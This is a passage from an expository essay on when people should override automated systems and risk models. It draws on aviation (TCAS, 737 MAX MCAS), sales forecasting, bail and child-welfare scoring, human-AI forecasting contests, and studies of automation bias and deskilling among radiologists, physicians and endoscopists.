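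MCAS had a narrow purpose but far too much control over the aircraft. Each activation could move the tail about four times as far as Boeing's original safety analysis had assumed, and the software could activate again after every correction, so nothing limited the harm a single false reading could do. TCAS has no backup unit either, but when it fails it usually stops giving instructions, which leaves the crew and controller where they would have been without it.

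The person or system with better data is more likely to be right. At Überlingen, the Zurich controller's radar picture could be 12 seconds old, and the pilots could see only lights in a dark sky. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were better informed than the software because they could compare both sides' instruments and feel what the aircraft was doing, while MCAS did not check the second sensor.

Asking is the obvious remedy, but it is impossible when time is short. With another two minutes, the Tupolev's crew could have told the controller about the advisory, and he could have checked on the Boeing. They had 36 seconds, and their brief exchange took several of them. The pilots of flight 610, by contrast, fought MCAS for minutes. A real stall does require quick action, but pilots already had a separate stall warning and training in how to recover.

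The strictest part of the TCAS rule forbids pilots from manoeuvring opposite to the system's instruction, even when they are confident. The need for coordination justifies this ban, because the other crew's safety depends on the pilot being predictable. The Air Force can let an F-16 pilot cancel an automatic recovery from a dive towards the ground because no other aircraft is coordinating with that manoeuvre. It can therefore be right to let a machine act first and still let the pilot overrule it. MCAS had no second aircraft to coordinate with either, so coordination could not justify a design that kept resisting its pilots.

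Any assessment of a machine's reliability has to include how people respond when it fails. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would set off several other alarms at the same time. TCAS also had flaws. The older version on the aircraft over Japan could not reverse its advisories in that situation. Version 7.1, which has more capable reversals, is now mandatory in Europe.

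US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail more than pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Pilots also learn about MCAS and use a simulator to practise for its failure.

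## Judges, planners and caseworkers who overrule predictions

TCAS has priority partly because pilots rarely have information about the other aircraft that the system lacks. In slower work, such as forecasting sales or deciding who should get bail, people often have information that a statistical model wasn't given. They also make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can count how often overruling the model helps.

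To evaluate an override, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. This is easy for a sales forecast, because customers buy about the same amount whatever the planner predicts. It is much harder for bail decisions, because nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a court date.

### Sales forecasts that planners adjust

Many companies forecast the sales of each product with simple software, and planners then change some of the forecasts by hand. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than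 raising it.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) give more detail in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier version of the study. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products and forecast monthly, and the fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly. The software used only past sales. The planners met colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and also knew about promotions, price changes, the weather and stock levels. For each product and period, the researchers compared the error in the software's forecast with the error in the planners' final forecast.

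| | Error when planners raised the forecast | Error when planners lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, median | 20.2% before, 17.6% after | 20.7% before, 15.7% after |
| Manufacturers, average | 29.1% before, 39.6% after | 46.9% before, 26.6% after |
| Retailer, median | 21.2% before, 43.2% after | 25.0% before, 20.9% after |
| Retailer, average | 32.1% before, 64.9% after | 40.9% before, 28.5% after |

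Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the average rose, because a few very large mistakes outweighed many modest improvements. At the retailer, raising forecasts roughly doubled the error. Fildes and colleagues generally blame optimism, but they also found that the retailer's staff often confused how much they expected to sell with how much they wanted in stock, so some of its worst forecasts were actually decisions about inventory.

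Small changes did badly partly because planners often moved the forecast the wrong way. When manufacturers raised a forecast by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's forecast only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%.

Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 boxes and a planner raises this to 104. If sales are 110, the error falls from 10 boxes to 6, and if they are 95, it grows from 5 to 9. The change reduces the error by at most 4 boxes, and it adds 4 whenever the direction is wrong. A planner who picks the right direction 55% of the time therefore reduces the error by at most 0.4 boxes on average, and one who picks it 36% of the time increases it by at least 1.1, not counting what the company spends on the meeting to adjust the forecast.

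Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make small changes when they don't fully trust their information and want to hedge. In experiments, people also see patterns in random fluctuations and adjust forecasts without any new information. In one experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept doing this even though a display showed that it was making their forecasts worse and costing them money.

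Banning small changes gave mixed results when the researchers simulated it on later data. Removing the smaller half of the changes reduced the median error where planners had raised forecasts. Where planners had lowered them, it did not improve the manufacturers' forecasts and made the retailer's worse, because small reductions had often been right. Halving every change also reduced errors for raised forecasts but increased the average error for lowered ones.

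Some of the planners' work only made up for poor software. At the retailer, a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales was more accurate than both the software and the planners. A company in this position should improve its software before it asks how much human judgment adds.

### Bail judges who depart from a risk score

In a large city in the eastern United States, software scores each arrested person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

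The judges received a report that listed the software's inputs and several things the software didn't use. These included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges, and warnings from court staff, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges usually made up their minds from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen.

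A judge might override the software just because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. The software would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would have committed misconduct, a rate of 12.5%, the judge's choices raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

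But the judge detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to defendants at random within each shift and period. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score. At the lower scores, at least one judge usually did release everyone, so the line needed little extending.

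An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software would have at the same release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate is less certain. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that the people the judges jailed were, on average, less likely to do either than the people they released.

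The result depends heavily on how the researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released. If they had allowed for every possibility, from none of these defendants offending to all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient real judge, still gives a share of at least 87%.

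Judges might also care more about violence than about missed court dates, which would make them look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the test is fairer here than it would be for sentencing, where judges have several legitimate aims.

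### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the software. Results for individual judges were too noisy to identify these better judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had very probably done worse than the software with the rest. The two groups overrode the software about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

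The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group, using only the data available to the original software. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the software lacked. The researchers had sorted the judges by their results, so luck could explain part of the gap, but judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

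The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with warnings in their reports, which did predict misconduct. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

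The weaker judges also demanded money bail more often. To set bail well, a judge has to guess what a defendant can pay, and the report contained nothing about the defendant's finances. A judge who guesses too high may jail someone they meant to release. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from managing defendants well rather than predicting their behavior.

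The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the software. A model of how they used all the information the researchers could code from the reports accounts for only about 1 point of that increase. Some of the rest is probably due to the same judge treating similar people differently on different days.

Judges also have reasons to follow a recommendation that have little to do with its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes a judge's risk of blame, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found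 that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Overrides did better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the score is high enough, they need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong data, making some scores too high or too low.

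De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test whether staff would follow wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among calls whose correct score was in the highest group, staff investigated about the same share whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

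Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The screen placed some calls in a group that staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all the calls in that group and 57% of those that didn't belong there. Below the highest scores, they hardly distinguished inflated scores from correct ones. Perhaps screeners look harder for signs of danger than for reassurance because they fear missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but follow ones that were mistakenly light.

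This study does not estimate what happened to children whose calls the staff dropped. It mainly judges staff decisions against the corrected score, which is only a better prediction than the displayed one. For calls that staff investigated, the researchers also checked whether the visiting social worker opened a case. Among those with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the calls whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. That is good evidence that staff chose the right calls, though opening a case is itself a human judgment.

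The screeners had two advantages over the bail judges. They had heard the call, which was not part of the model's input, and they could look up the family's records, which were often correct where the model's input was wrong. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who started later would do as well, which is Bainbridge's worry that unused skills fade.

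The screeners may have disagreed with the wrong scores without noticing that anything was wrong with them, because someone who judges each call mainly on its own evidence will disagree most often with the scores that are furthest off. But they still gave the model some weight. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the calls that belonged in the highest group, up from 58%. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, which protected them when it was wrong.

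### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a model's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the model is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their research review that studies of automation bias mostly involve cockpits, medical diagnosis and the control of machinery, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predicting what people will do, such as how students will perform or which defendants will return to court.

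Nobody can reliably predict what a defendant will do, so even an excellent model is often wrong. If it is right about 85 defendants in 100, a judge will see 15 errors. A judge who remembers those errors but doesn't keep track of their own will think the model is worse than it is.

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an imperfect model more readily if they may adjust its forecasts, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as knowingly giving up some accuracy for some control. An employer can benefit from allowing such adjustments. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and a person's by 15. If staff ignore the model half the time, the average error is 12.5. If being allowed to move each forecast by up to 2 points led them to always use the model, the average error would be at most 12, even if every change they made was wrong.

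Letting people make small changes to a model's forecasts makes them more willing to use it, but it probably doesn't make good use of what they know. A planner who learns that a supermarket is about to run a promotion may need to double a forecast, and a limit of 2 points would prevent that. The limit would still allow the small changes that did the least good in the companies Fildes and colleagues studied. An employer could let planners make small changes without explanation and require a stated reason for larger ones.

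### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

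Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built *AutoAnalysis*, a review of experiments with generative AI. It uses AI agents to find the papers, extract the results and update the totals. By 26 October 2026, it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The newer evidence supports the earlier finding.

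Whether a combination looks successful depends on the comparison, as two invented tasks show.

| Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from the person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 85 | +15 | −5 |
| 90 | 70 | 92 | +2 | +2 |

In the first task, the person improves greatly with the AI's help but still makes the AI's answers worse. This is why the 2026 review can report that people gain most from AI when it outperforms them, while the 2024 review found losses in the same situation. A company that tests only whether its staff do better with AI than without it would miss the 5-point loss.

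The estimate of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the experiments that fit the general pattern worst. The comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably been a little lucky. The AI agents that run the review can also make mistakes, but a second AI system rechecked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

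Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the trial where clinicians steered a guidewire with AI, success also depended on which movement each controlled. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such patterns don't prove cause, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. But dividing the work avoids Bainbridge's problem of asking a person to check a machine that is better at the task.

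### Human and AI forecasters in 2026

The software in the sales, bail and hotline studies was simple. Machines can now also forecast events that have no ready-made table of data, such as elections and company results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

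The best human forecasters still do about as well as the best bots, however. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

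The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) expects general-purpose models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026, about six months behind specialised systems.

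A person with an average forecasting record therefore has little reason to overrule one of these systems on a question where both have the same public information. Even a person who is equally good would usually do better to average the two forecasts. If both have errors with variance *σ*² and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the average of the two has an error variance of

*σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2.

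Averaging two forecasts halves the variance when their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might if both forecasters rely on the same news. A second forecaster helps mainly by knowing or noticing things the first does not.

Alexander thinks AI should next be tested on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions about overrides usually depend on such forecasts. A judge needs to know what a defendant will do if released, and a planner needs to know how a price cut will affect sales. A system's success at predicting events that no contestant can influence doesn't show that it can predict the effects of a choice.

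### Recording and scoring overrides

Private information is a good reason to override a model, but the weaker bail judges had it too and used it badly. To find out which kinds of private information help, an organisation has to record why people overrode the model and later check whether they were right.

Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with space for notes, but planners kept notes so haphazardly that they couldn't use them to explain their own past changes to forecasts. The researchers suggest making planners choose a reason from a standard list, which might discourage changes based on a hunch and would let the company compare one promotion with the next. A year of such records might look like this, using invented numbers.

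| Reason for the change | Number of changes | Average error of the software | Average error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion planned | 200 | 30% | 20% |
| Large customer leaving | 50 | 40% | 25% |
| "Forecast looks low" | 300 | 15% | 18% |

Overall, the planners' changes reduce the average error from about 23% to 19%, but those made for the most common reason make the forecasts worse. A manager who saw only the total would miss this and leave the planners alone. The company should stop accepting that reason and add promotions to the model, since they happen often enough for software to learn their effect. Planners could then concentrate on rare events such as the loss of a customer.

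Scoring individuals takes more data than most organisations have. The bail judges each handled about 600 cases and released about 500 people on average. With a misconduct rate near 15%, chance could move a judge's result by up to about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the software. A ranking of staff based on a few dozen overrides will mostly reflect luck. Scoring the reasons for overrides across the whole staff is a safer way to begin.

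Scoring can also change how people behave. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who expect software to correct their forecasts may distort them in advance, for example by doubling a change they know the software will halve. Staff who expect blame only when an override fails will stop overriding, much as judges before elections followed advice to detain. A fair record would therefore also count the times someone accepted a bad recommendation despite having evidence against it.

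When an override prevents an organisation from observing the outcome, the organisation has to plan how it will evaluate overrides before it makes the decisions. A hotline could assign calls to screeners at random, as the bail court in effect assigned cases to judges. Some screeners would then investigate calls that others would have dropped, and the results of those visits would help show what investigating the dropped calls would have found.

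## Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

Medical researchers can measure automation bias directly because they can use scans and case histories whose diagnosis they already know, whereas nobody can find out whether a defendant in jail would have missed court. They attach wrong advice to some of the cases and count how often doctors follow it. Other experiments have found doctors making the opposite mistake, ignoring advice that would have helped.

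### Errors of omission and commission

The method comes from aviation psychology. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. Each had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

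An error of omission is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid didn't flag it. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Over 100 events, students with the aid had six chances to make each kind of error. They missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

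They still did better overall, as the average number of correct responses shows.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no instruction (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about one more correct response for every eight times it worked and about one fewer for every two times it failed. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed in about 20% of events.

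Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The task was dull and the students had nothing at stake, but professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

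### Radiologists and planted ratings

Dratsch and colleagues applied the method to radiology in 2023. Sánchez (2026) describes their study in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

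| Experience of the reader | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half the scans wrong when the AI rating was wrong. The experiment used no real AI system and put no patient at risk, and its 30% error rate is far higher than hospitals would tolerate. It also compares right advice with wrong advice, without comparing either to no advice, so part of each gap may come from correct ratings helping the readers.

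In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked aneurysms on them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. This fits the idea that experience protects people, but each group gave only 30 ratings with AI and 30 without, too few to show that experts are immune.

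Errors of omission may be the greater danger in screening, because a reader has little reason to look again at a scan the AI has cleared. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study can't show how many cancers a screening programme would miss this way.

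Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Perhaps doctors who are unsure rely on whatever second opinion they have.

Experiments with planted errors show how doctors respond when AI is wrong, but hospitals also need to know how often it is wrong and how much it helps the rest of the time. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI supported the reading. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per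 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Automation bias may have led radiologists to miss some cancers in the trial, but they still found more overall with AI than without it.

### Language models with planted errors

A language model can offer a whole diagnosis and reasons for it, which are harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

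Physicians with sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

If the flawed advice did not lower scores on the three cases where the recommendations were sound, the whole gap comes from the other three, at about 28 points per case. That is a large gap for doctors who had just spent 20 hours learning to be careful. The course may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial also can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the lost benefit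 of good advice.

Signs of copying are harder to find in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than guessing, which is some evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments. This evidence is limited because the researchers didn't plant any errors, and a doctor who copied a correct assessment might write much the same note as one who reached it alone.

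### Correct advice that doctors ignore

A doctor who ignored all AI advice would never make an error of commission, but would gain nothing from the AI either. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a result close to this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six complex written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and some could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

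The two-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was small enough that the true effect might be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, but this difference could also be due to chance. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they didn't test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on tasks where information arrived in stages.

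Better evidence on the reasons comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's predictions and sometimes saw patient information that the AI lacked. The patient information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image.

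Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, then sees a shadow on an X-ray that raises the odds to 4 to 1. The AI also reports odds of 4 to 1. If the evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its report adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. Radiologists who count the same evidence twice become too confident when the AI agrees with them. When it disagrees, those who give it too little weight stick too closely to their own reading.

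Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. He calls the second error automation neglect. A course that only made doctors more sceptical would reduce excessive deference but worsen automation neglect.

This also makes hospital records hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. If about one flag in ten is false, their trust in the AI had become about right, but if one in three is false, they were missing most of the AI's mistakes. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also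 nearly doubled, which may have left less time to question the flags. Patient mortality didn't change, which suggests there was no large harm, but it would probably not reveal a modest rise in missed clots or false diagnoses. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others rejected almost none.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this among doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

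| Period | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% is probably too large to be due to chance. It occurred at all four centres, and all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the size and spread of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

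The bottom row of the table does not fit that reading well. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although a randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth. Doctors might have become less attentive whether the AI was on or off, but a change in the patients or the pace of work would also lower detection in both cases. The pace of work did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

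Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. If they were hurrying, that could explain much of the fall. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain despite the statistical adjustments. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall was also steepest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck.

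In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. In their view, this is dangerous only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

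A Norwegian trial has since tested whether the effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

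| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before they had it. The Polish estimate was a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma. Although one study counted polyps and the other adenomas, the Norwegian result is consistent with a small lasting loss among experienced doctors and makes one as large as the Polish drop unlikely. It is less informative about inexperienced doctors, who were still learning during the trial and could have improved enough to hide a loss.

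Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The drop, if it was real, may therefore have come from a habit of waiting for the AI's prompts, which fades once doctors stop using AI for good. That would be less worrying than lost skill, but doctors could still do worse when their hospital's AI fails for an afternoon, because they, like the Polish doctors, would be used to working with it.

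The Polish result could also affect how researchers judge the AI itself. In the three months after the AI was introduced, doctors did 2.9 percentage points better with it than without it, but even with it they did 3.1 points worse than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups have grown used to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before each trial.

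### Remedies and what they cost

Warning people is easy and helps slightly. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must check every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. A briefing about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6. It didn't reduce errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction prompts people to check, while they get no such prompt when the system is silent.

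Doctors can also record their own judgment before they see the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order. Because researchers can see every change of mind, they can count how often the advice corrected a doctor's mistake and how often it misled one. But the studies weren't designed to test whether the order improves decisions. Recording a judgment first requires a full human reading of every case, which would use up much of the time that AI saved in Swedish breast screening. It could also make under-use worse. If the physicians in the GPT-4 trial went wrong by sticking to their first impressions, asking them to write those impressions down first may not help.

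Better experimental evidence supports showing physicians how doubtful each recommendation is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

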